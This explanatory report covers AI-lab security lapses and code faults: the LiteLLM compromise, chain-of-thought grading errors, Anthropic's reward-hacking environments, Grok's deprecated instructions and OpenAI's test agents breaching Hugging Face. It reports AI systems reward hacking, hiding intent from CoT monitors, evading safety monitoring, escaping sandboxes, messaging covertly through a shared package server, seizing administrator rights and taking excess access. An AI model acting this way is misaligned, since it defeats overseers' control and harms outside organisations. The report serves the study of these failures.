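The malicious release in October came from the official pipeline, so it carried a genuine signature, and a user who checked only the signature would have accepted it. However, the build records for the Docker image named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". A person could easily overlook the extra hyphen, but a program that compared the two names before installing would have refused the image.

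This check worked only because the attacker used a lookalike repository. With the owner's token, the attacker could have tried to put the malware into the real repository. If that had worked, the record would have shown the correct source. SLSA's build levels cover how a package was made from its source code, but not whether that code is safe, which still depends on people reviewing changes.

LiteLLM has since changed its signing method again, so that releases from 15 November no longer depend on a stored signing key that an attacker could steal. An attacker who can run the official workflow would still get a signed package. On 2 November, LiteLLM also announced changes to its release schedule, which may reduce the pressure that led it to relax the approval rule.

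### What NIST asks of AI developers

NIST, the US standards agency, published voluntary guidance on these problems in 2024 as SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It adapts NIST's general advice on secure software for companies that train AI models, companies that build products on them, and organisations that buy those products.

It asks developers to verify the integrity, origin and security of models, datasets and other AI components they acquire, and to scan them for malicious content before use. It also asks them to protect training code, data and model weights from unauthorised access and changes. NIST's general framework, on which the AI guidance builds, adds that developers should separate and protect their software development environments. The shared pipeline that LiteLLM used before March did not meet that recommendation.

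NIST mostly describes the results it wants and leaves the methods to the developer. It does not set a waiting period for updates or a deadline for revoking a leaked key. A company could therefore follow the guidance in good faith and still accept version 1.107.0 if it treated a valid signature as enough proof of integrity and origin.

Under the guidance, developers should also track the libraries, frameworks and pipelines they used to build each model. Such a record would not have stopped either attack, but it would have let a developer quickly find out afterwards which training runs had used a malicious version of a package, and which credentials were on the machines that ran them.

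## Old and faulty code that changed how models behave: Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI

The attackers behind the malicious LiteLLM releases wanted other people's keys, but faulty code can also change how an AI model behaves by accident. This is possible because code calculates the scores used in training and assembles the instructions that a finished model reads. Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have each described such faults in their own systems. The simplest was a reversed sign in OpenAI's code in 2019.

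### The reversed reward of 2019

OpenAI's researchers were training a language model to continue passages of text in a positive tone. Their program gave cheerful continuations a high reward and gloomy ones a low reward. It then subtracted a KL penalty, which grew as the model's writing strayed from that of the original model. The penalty kept the text fluent, since a model can otherwise drift towards strange strings of words that earn a high reward.

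*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that refactoring the code, which means reorganising it without intending to change what it does, introduced a bug that reversed the signs of the reward and the KL penalty.

Suppose the model can continue a sentence about dinner with "and the soup was wonderful" or "and the soup was vile". The table uses invented numbers, and the intended total is the reward minus the penalty. Training makes the output with the highest total more likely. The third output is gibberish, which shows why the second reversal mattered.

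| Output | Reward | Penalty | Intended total | Total reversed | Total and penalty both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and the soup was wonderful" | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| "and the soup was vile" | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| "soup of of the soup" | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |

Reversing the total turns the penalty for strange text into a bonus, so the gibberish scores highest. Reversing the penalty as well turns that bonus back into a penalty, but the reward stays reversed, so the fluent, gloomy sentence scores highest. This matches the researchers' result, which was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

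A quick check of whether the scoring code rated a cheerful sentence higher than a gloomy one would have caught the bug before training began. Rereading the changed lines is less reliable, because a minus sign is easy to miss.

### Training on written reasoning by accident

Anthropic's fault was harder to spot because it concerned which information the scoring code had access to. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers search this text for signs of cheating, usually with another model. In 2025 OpenAI tested such a monitor on a model that had to make software tests pass. The monitor had access to both the model's reasoning and its actions, and it was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

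The method works only if the model writes down what it is doing. In Priya's training environment, a model could earn the full score by deleting the failing test. A second model might grade each attempt and read the reasoning. If the first model writes "I'll delete the failing test" in one attempt and "I'll tidy up the test folder" in another, but deletes the test both times, the grader might mark down only the first attempt. Training would then make the second kind more common. The model would still cheat, but its reasoning would give the monitor less evidence of it. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, on the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's warning that such training "can cause a model to hide its intent".

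Anthropic tries to keep reasoning away from its scoring code for the same reason. But on 31 August 2026 it reported that it had accidentally trained on the reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It traced this to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments. While looking for the cause, it found other problems that came from "messy code accumulating over time".

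In an earlier risk report, from April 2026, Anthropic wrote that scoring code had received the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes (single attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

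*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, counts this as at least the second independent error of its kind at the company. An earlier one had exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood argues that somebody could have found the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random samples of exactly what the scoring code received. If 8% of samples contain the fault, the chance that none of 100 random samples contains it is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. For a fault in 0.01% of samples, the same check would find nothing about 99 times out of 100.

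Redwood also proposes an automatic check, which can cover many more samples than the manual one. A program changes only the reasoning in an attempt and recalculates the score. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the scoring code probably has access to the reasoning. Redwood says it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic. The manual check also works only if the person doing it has been told that visible reasoning is a fault.

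OpenAI made the same mistake. It built a system to detect this kind of training and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during past training runs. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Redwood Research saw a draft of OpenAI's analysis and mostly agreed with it. Its remaining concern, described in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, is that the training could have suppressed rare statements. The grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned a harmful goal in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while OpenAI's overall measure of monitoring stayed the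 same. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed this kind of evidence.

### The freeze on Anthropic's training environments

Many environments at Anthropic had the same fault as Priya's, which let a model earn a high score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In February 2026, while Mythos Preview was still in training, Anthropic noticed that the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments. It had learned to do this in training environments that mentioned a reviewer, and did it even on tasks that mentioned none. It was also earning a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic restored a copy of the weights from before the behaviour appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the environments.

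By the spring, Anthropic's staff were building environments faster than they could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and new faults appeared faster than people could fix or remove them.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments, the ones used to train its actual models, for about a month. Its quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the shared software and added technical measures to make accidental training on reasoning less likely. Every environment and scoring rule now had to follow an agreed specification. Meanwhile, the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. A repaired environment had to pass a new certification before being used in another training run.

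Anthropic flagged over 10% of its production environments during the freeze. The faults included reward hacks, broken tasks and wrong settings, so the share of environments that rewarded cheating may be smaller. The figure also doesn't account for how many attempts a model made in each environment, and a faulty environment matters more the more often a model uses it.

Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of the monitors' correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. A long queue may have encouraged this, since dismissing a warning avoids repair work. Anthropic has been tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. Requiring a second reviewer might also help, provided that person checks the evidence instead of relying on the first reviewer.

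In a test described in the April report, a key part of Anthropic's monitoring caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. It did not reliably catch models that completed only the scored part of a task, or that stated a wrong answer confidently enough for the grader to accept it.

### Eighty faulty environments

To see what these faults can do when nobody removes them, Anthropic trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real training environments that contained them. In some of these environments, monitoring had caught a model cheating during at least one real training run. In the rest, a quality review had found a way to cheat.

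Anthropic then tested the model in a range of situations, some based on the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems during security tests. The model could issue commands as usual, but another language model made up every response, so no command reached a real machine.

The model tried hard to get high scores and was willing to do potentially harmful things for them. It broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to the company and to other companies. It was willing to tamper with the code that calculated its reward, and to give dangerous advice about biological weapons when a grader would reward it. It also tried repeatedly to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

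For comparison, Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before the extra training and on several of its publicly available models. None of them misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic concluded that a lot of reward hacking in training can lead a model to carry out long series of harmful actions to complete a task.

Comparing the trained model with its earlier version is more useful than comparing it with the public models, which differ from it in many other ways. But this comparison still measures the effect of the extra training as a whole. To isolate the effect of the faults, a researcher would train another copy on the same 80 tasks with the scoring repaired. If that copy also attacked simulated systems, the pressure to score highly would be the cause, whether or not the scoring was faulty.

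The experiment also used an unusually high concentration of faulty environments. All 80 were exploitable, whereas Anthropic had flagged over 10% of its normal mix, and not always for reward hacking. The experiment therefore shows what a concentrated set of faults can do to a model, but it is weaker evidence of what a few faults among many sound environments would do.

Finally, a model may act differently on real machines than in a simulation. Anthropic's public models did better in these tests, but the real incidents of 2026 showed that this did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

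### Grok's old instructions

xAI described a fault in its chatbot Grok that did not involve training. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, the company changed code that prepared the material Grok received when it answered posts on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that the change accidentally brought in "deprecated instructions", meaning old ones that programmers had marked as no longer for use. These instructions affected how Grok interpreted X users' posts.

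Grok then praised Adolf Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hatred online. The code was active for 16 hours. ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, adds that the update was meant to make Grok behave more like a human.

A chatbot's software normally combines standing instructions with the user's message and gives both to the model. An instruction to match the tone of a discussion, for example, would be harmless in a gardening thread but could produce extremist replies in an extremist thread. xAI said the old code had made Grok susceptible to existing posts, including ones with extremist views. It called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*.

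Before xAI's apology, Czopek (2025) offered another explanation in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Czopek pointed to a deliberate change by xAI, which had told Grok over the 4 July weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek also thought that Grok's training had probably played a part.

Both changes may have contributed. xAI had better access to its own code, but it had an interest in blaming a forgotten instruction rather than a deliberate one or the model itself. Running the same posts through Grok with each instruction removed in turn would help show what each contributed.

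xAI froze Grok's public account on X, although people could still use the chatbot privately, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system around it and published Grok's new instructions. Because the fault that xAI described lay outside the weights, it could be fixed without retraining the model.

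### New abilities and new dispositions

An ability is something a model or system can do, while a disposition is how readily it does so. For example, Tom's old key gave Priya's agent a new ability.

The reversed reward of 2019 gave the model a new disposition. It could already write gloomy sentences because it had learned from a great deal of human writing, but the bug made it write them far more often. Grok's old instructions also changed its disposition, but only while they were in use. The model could evidently write hateful posts without any change to its weights.

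Anthropic's experiment with the 80 environments also mostly shows what the model was willing to do. Training may have made the model better at breaking into systems as well. A fair check would be to instruct the earlier version to attack the same simulated targets and see whether it could.

The accidental training on reasoning is harder to classify. A model might learn to leave out thoughts it could easily have written down, which is a disposition, or to work out hard problems without writing anything, which is an ability. Redwood expects mostly the first. Anthropic considered it plausible that the error also had some effect on abilities. In one Anthropic test, which requires a model to complete a secret side task without revealing it, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long written reasoning, compared with roughly none for previous models. That rise is poor evidence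 about the error because the earlier Opus 4.6 had been trained with the same fault.

The distinction affects which defence will work. Revoking a key limits what a system can do even if its model is disposed to misuse the key. Repairing a scoring rule can prevent a bad disposition from forming, but a model that already has the skills needed for misuse may still use them when told to.

### How much was the code's fault

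In the 2019 case, the bug explains nearly all of the model's behavior, because the same training with the correct signs would have rewarded cheerful text. How much the code explains Grok's behavior depends on how far one trusts xAI's account.

The role of faulty code is less clear for Anthropic's models. The company says that faulty environments contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour, and its experiment suggests that they can. But an earlier Anthropic study, quoted by thezvi in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, found that the effect depends on how training presents the cheating. A model that learned to cheat in real coding environments also began to sabotage research and cooperate with bad actors. When the training described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the other bad behaviour, so a fault in the scoring code was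 not enough by itself to cause it.

Missing training environments can affect a model's behaviour as much as faulty ones. During early use inside Anthropic, Mythos Preview sometimes took more access than it should have or destroyed things to get around an obstacle. Anthropic thought a lack of environments covering such situations was an important cause, though errors in existing ones may have contributed. It added environments that penalised this behaviour.

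In a later Anthropic investigation of the test incidents, researchers looked for the origin of the models' habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. They found no single root cause. The habit appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Adding environments designed to teach better behaviour reduced it. These findings make faulty environments a less complete explanation of the incidents, but they do not contradict the 80-environment experiment, which mainly concerned willingness to do harm for a high score.

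Redwood also doubts that accidental scoring is the main reason Anthropic's models leave things out of their reasoning. It suspects that ordinary training on the models' answers has a larger effect, because what a model learns about writing good answers carries over to its reasoning. If so, Anthropic could fix every leak in its scoring code and still have models whose reasoning is incomplete.

Better programming practice could have prevented the reversed sign and the exposed reasoning, since in both cases the code did something its programmers had not intended. But a grader that accepts a confident wrong answer may be working as designed, and fixing that requires a better way to judge answers.

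## Wide internal access and unreviewed tools: the warnings at OpenAI

Anthropic's staff found many of their faulty training environments after the company paused other changes to make time for checks. At OpenAI, some employees had complained for years that the company did not make enough time for security. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), which NDTV published in full in November, draws on five unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said staff began raising concerns before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and took them to top managers and the board. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

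The report followed OpenAI's disclosure in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. But most of the complaints concern everyday habits, such as who can read the code, where researchers keep their notes, and who checks a tool after someone changes it.

### The complaints and OpenAI's replies

| Complaint | Who made it | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Most code was in one monorepo, so anyone with access to it could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work | Five people | Much of the most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. The monorepo does not hold all the code, critical details of the models, or the weights |
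| Much research documentation was on GitHub and on Slack, a workplace chat service, where a determined person could find it | Five people | OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work. One of the five agrees |
| OpenAI did not regularly review the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, and did not always test employees' changes to them | Three people | OpenAI now reviews its internal tools regularly |

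OpenAI disputes little of this. If it now reviews its tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive work, its earlier practice was presumably looser. Both accounts of the monorepo can be true, because "much" of the most sensitive work is not all of it, and shared training code can reveal valuable techniques even if the weights are stored elsewhere.

The complaint about sandboxes is more serious than it may seem, because ordinary work can leave a sandbox open to the internet. Suppose Priya opens a connection in her sandbox to download a package for an experiment, and the connection stays open after the experiment ends. A colleague then copies her sandbox for a test that relies on isolation, but the copy can still reach the internet. A routine connection test would reveal the problem in seconds.

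Two broader claims come almost entirely from the unnamed sources: that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information relatively easily, and that management knew this and put speed first. Reuters does not say when each person saw the practices they described, so some of what they saw may predate October 2024, when Dane Stuckey became OpenAI's chief information security officer. Will DePue, a former researcher who gave his name, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He left in April 2026, so his view is recent, but it is about the whole industry and does not confirm any particular lapse.

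OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states.

### Warnings from 2023 and 2024

By April 2023, an outsider had broken into OpenAI's internal messages and taken details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, reports that executives told the staff and the board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform law enforcement, because they did not believe the hacker had links to a foreign government.

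OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker got into only Slack channels that the whole company could read. This limits the damage, but it also supports the employees' complaint. If those channels contained details about GPT-4, a thief could have read them with any employee's account.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". According to three of Reuters' sources, he feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, and he shared the memo with some board members after the intrusion. He later said OpenAI had fired him after he raised his concerns with the board. OpenAI denied this and disagreed with his description of its security. The intrusion showed that an outsider could get in, but it is not evidence that China did.

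A wider investigation in 2024 suggested that OpenAI was not unusual. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers, in coordination with the State Department. Its founders told The Washington Times (2024) that people worked on their laptops in cafés, and that some ran experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. To protect their sources, the founders would not say which company had which problem, so readers cannot attribute any single finding to OpenAI.

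According to Gladstone, a security official reportedly saw no need to worry about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. Gladstone heard this from an insider who was relaying someone else's conversation, so the wording may have changed. The reasoning is poor in any case, since a thief can use a stolen technique without publishing the result. Google DeepMind responded that it takes security seriously, OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond, and the State Department said the assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views.

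### Outsiders reach OpenAI's code in 2026

The cybersecurity firm Hacktron AI reported a break-in that gives some support to the complaint about the monorepo. It said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

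Reuters does not explain how a ChatGPT account led to the code. The account was plausibly connected to company files, which would let whoever controlled it request anything its owner could read. Whatever the route, wide access made each account more valuable to an intruder. If every engineer can read most of the code, an attacker can target the engineer with the weakest protection.

Other independent researchers told The New York Times that they had found flaws exposing employees' internal messages, and others that could expose OpenAI's code and users' chat logs. In DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of the newspaper's September report, the researchers say OpenAI at first disregarded them. OpenAI says it acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported. Neither side's account includes the dates of the researchers'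 reports and OpenAI's fixes, which would settle the disagreement.

The same report has better evidence for one internal warning because the newspaper saw the messages, whereas most of what Reuters' sources described depends on memory. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

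### Why a confusing codebase protects less than it did

OpenAI's monorepo was dense and complicated, which Reuters suggests may once have deterred some attackers. Outsiders who open a large codebase find folders named after forgotten projects, several versions of the same program, and few explanations. Unlike employees, they cannot ask a colleague where to look.

Suppose a codebase has ten million lines, and a skilled programmer can read and understand 500 lines an hour. Reading all of it would take 20,000 hours, or about ten working years. If 200 copies of an AI agent each read 50,000 lines an hour, they would finish in one hour. These numbers are invented. A thief would need to find only the few thousand lines that matter, but the time this took used to provide most of the protection.

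An agent can start with a question such as "How does this company clean its training data?" It searches for likely words, opens a file, follows the file's references to other files, and writes down what each part does. It can then pass those notes to other copies of itself to continue the work. The thief gets a plain-language explanation and a list of the relevant files. The same agent might find the key that Priya overlooked in Tom's script if the thief asked it for old scripts that contain keys.

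*Defense Factory*, OpenAI's account of its own security work, also describes how agents can retain what they learn between sessions, build up a detailed understanding of a system, and combine several weaknesses into one attack. OpenAI thinks defenders have a structural advantage because they can give their agents direct access to their own code, but an intruder who can read the monorepo has much of that advantage too.

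Intruders also used to take longer to read code, which gave a company more time to notice them. If an intruder copies the code and has agents read it elsewhere, the company's monitoring can detect only the copying, and engineers routinely copy code to their own machines.

Agents still make mistakes. One might present an abandoned experiment as the company's actual method, and a thief without research staff could waste a lot of computing power before discovering the error. Companies can also use agents to look for security problems before a thief does. OpenAI's models search its systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Somebody still has to decide which colleagues should lose access after such a search. Separate repositories with their own permissions remain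 useful however good agents become at reading, because an agent cannot read a file that its account cannot open.

### OpenAI's security sprints

OpenAI had acknowledged part of the problem before the attack on Hugging Face. Its April 2026 cybersecurity plan named insider risk as a major concern and described steps to improve access controls, monitoring and records of who did what, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026).

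The larger effort came in August, when Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security, according to one of Reuters' sources. The company has since published a similar figure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences* reports that OpenAI assigned 25 per cent of its product engineers to an earlier "security sprint", a short period of concentrated work to find and fix flaws. The engineers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to investigate reported flaws, reproduce them in isolated environments and prepare fixes for review.

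OpenAI says more than 250 people took part in a recent sprint. It published weekly counts of urgent and serious findings that staff had marked as completed, but cautioned that these repairs had not necessarily been independently verified. Even verified repairs would be little evidence that OpenAI had addressed the employees' main complaint, because an engineer can fix hundreds of flaws in a monorepo without changing who can read it.

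In August OpenAI also paused some work with its most advanced models and introduced stricter sandboxing, network isolation and continuous security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

On 2 November, after Reuters had asked for comment, OpenAI announced plans for its next sprint. Researchers from Cathedral Systems, a young security company, will work alongside OpenAI's teams, using OpenAI's models to attack its defences. OpenAI is also raising its rewards for outsiders who report flaws. An exceptional finding can now earn up to $172,000, according to a company post on X reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Higher rewards may attract more reports, but OpenAI also needs enough staff to read them if researchers are right that it ignored some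 earlier ones.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, responds more directly to the complaint about sandboxes. The company says it has significantly restructured its internal research systems since the Hugging Face incident. Models now run in sandboxes with restricted privileges, inside virtual machines (simulated computers that separate a program from the real machine), on clusters with no internet connection. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to break out. These tests could catch an opening like the one Priya left, even if nobody remembers making it. However, OpenAI designed these measures to contain its models, and they do not stop an employee from reading a colleague's research notes.

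### Anthropic's effort and Cathedral's intrusion

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April 2026, about four months before OpenAI's August reassignment. Anthropic says it did so because well-resourced attackers would want Mythos Preview, its staff were using so many autonomous agents that older methods of controlling access were no longer suitable, and it was adding new infrastructure quickly. The security team could override other work, including research, where necessary.

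Several of the changes address weaknesses like those Reuters' sources described at OpenAI. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that stays in place even when its holder doesn't need it. If engineers have to request access for each task, someone who steals an engineer's account may be able to reach very little with it.

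Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The malware in LiteLLM's March releases could still have collected credentials there, but the network would have blocked it from sending them out unless somebody had approved the attackers' address. Internal services at Anthropic now have to verify each other's identity before communicating, which the model servers affected by ShadowMQ generally did not do. The company also retired old infrastructure settings and shared internal services, and it now automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

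At Anthropic, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved to security and safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. OpenAI's sprint involved more people, but the numbers are hard to compare because the companies differ in size and Anthropic's figure includes work on reliability and privacy.

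Most of this information about Anthropic comes from the company itself, while much of the information about OpenAI comes from its critics. This makes Anthropic look better than it might if the sources were comparable.

In the autumn, Cathedral tested Anthropic's security through a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral's founders previously worked at the US Department of Government Efficiency, and one of them, Marko Elez, published xAI's private key in 2025. Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then tried business software from other suppliers, and their AI agents found a way in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

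Cathedral says it reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, and Slack messages in which employees discussed advanced models. Anthropic says the access covered a "limited set" of sales, human resources, and IT systems, and that the exposed data included contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights, or customers' conversations with its models. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company closed the access the same day.

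These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic's list of what Cathedral did not reach does not include employees' Slack messages, which can contain algorithmic insights. Whether the intrusion exposed any valuable insights depends on what those messages said, and neither company has published them.

Both companies have an interest in how serious the intrusion sounds, since Cathedral sells security services and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report, Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed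 its outside software suppliers better.

Anthropic had faced a complaint similar to the one at OpenAI. A developer who resigned publicly in September criticised the company for discussing critical work on ordinary workplace tools such as Slack, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*.

### Ordinary lapses and lapses for a spy's target

Some of these practices would worry any software company's security team, while others matter mainly because foreign intelligence services want what AI developers have. An open letter that OpenAI published in 2026, and that Anthropic also signed, helps distinguish the two because it is addressed to organisations of every kind. It asks them to apply least privilege when they replace or upgrade systems, as TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI* reports. Business Standard's *Another AI open letter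 arrives* notes that the letter also lists excessive permissions and misconfigured systems among the long-standing weaknesses that attackers exploit.

By that standard, leaving changes to sandboxes untested was lax for any company. A sandbox exists to provide security, and an untested change can remove that security. Ignoring outside reports of flaws would also be an ordinary lapse, if the researchers' account is right.

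Whether the monorepo was lax is harder to judge. Many software companies let engineers read most of the code because this helps them fix problems and avoid duplicating work, and because a competitor would gain little from most of it. Strict least privilege would forbid this, but few companies apply the rule so strictly to reading code. The practice is riskier at an AI developer, where the code may contain techniques that took years of research. If OpenAI did keep its most sensitive work in separate repositories, the monorepo was lax mainly by the standard expected of a company that foreign states target.

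Using Slack for research is also common, but it was unusual to put details of GPT-4 in channels that every employee could read. Companies normally limit valuable trade secrets to the people who work on them. Working on a laptop in a café is common too, and usually safe enough with an encrypted disk and a good login, but it is a bad habit for someone a foreign intelligence service might follow there.

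OpenAI's decision not to inform law enforcement in 2023 depended on executives being right that the hacker had no foreign government behind them, and investigators were better placed to check that. The same decision would be unremarkable at another company that had lost no customer data.

Anthropic's weakness in October was also a common one. Stamos described connecting outside applications to company systems as an acute problem for the whole industry, and Cathedral was only a few months old when it exploited it. Anthropic switched off the affected services and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the problem.

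## Shared test environments: the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic depended on outside firms for its business software and some of its security tests. In 2026, AI agents under test for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside organisations' systems without permission. The largest case began in an environment that OpenAI ran itself, while most of the others began in environments run by one testing firm that all four companies had hired.

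The tests measured how well a model can hack. In a common format called capture-the-flag, the model has to break into a simulated company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using a model to hack, because they would hide what the model can do. This leaves the sandbox as the main protection for everyone outside the test.

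### OpenAI's package server and its shared credential

In OpenAI's research environment, each training or test run had its own container, an isolated workspace on a shared machine. An agent in a container could run commands, write programs and install packages. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it set network rules separately and that they varied between runs. Some runs were not allowed to use the internet, while others could read web pages through a service that OpenAI controlled.

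OpenAI ran its own package server, using JFrog's Artifactory, to avoid connecting every container directly to public package stores such as PyPI. The server fetched packages from the public stores and supplied them to the containers. This is a sensible arrangement, but it meant that every container using the server could reach a machine with internet access.

By design, many runs logged in to the server with the same credential. OpenAI doesn't explain the choice, though one credential is less work to manage than thousands for runs that may last a few hours. But the server can't tell the runs apart by their login. Suppose Priya's run and 500 others use one credential, and one of them starts behaving oddly. An engineer has to work out from other records which run is responsible, and cancelling the credential stops all 501 from installing packages. The shared credential therefore worked against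 one of the environment's aims, since OpenAI lists poor attribution of agents' network activity among the risks its controls were meant to reduce.

OpenAI issued the credential so that agents could download packages, but agents in different runs could also use it to leave each other messages on the server, without exploiting any flaw. A separate, download-only credential for each run would have been closer to least privilege, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the later intrusion. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, and agents reached the internet again two days later.

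### Who knew, and who could stop the run

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using these messages and noticed instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI's account doesn't name the team or anyone the team told. The researchers in charge of the experiment could presumably have stopped it, but it isn't clear that anyone had the job of deciding whether they should.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research environment. The on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and found that its agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They advised that the run could continue.

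This decision is the most puzzling of the series, because the people on duty understood much of what was happening and evidently had a say in whether it continued. Perhaps they thought a hacking test was bound to set off security alarms. They also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before.

Staff discovered this only after the agents' heavy use made the server unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July, investigators found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt server running the next day.

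According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' messages at that time or see why they mattered. On-call staff had identified the messages eight days earlier. The leaders may therefore have seen the compromise mainly as a flaw in JFrog's software, which OpenAI reported to JFrog on 6 July. If they had understood the messages' importance, someone might have asked what the agents would try next.

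OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Its report does not name the person who approved the restart. Just after midnight UTC, agents reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Nobody at OpenAI stopped the tests during those three days.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff back to ExploitGym. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI then blocked all runs of the test.

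Stopping the models involved took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version still in use. Apparently nobody had a complete list of where the models were running.

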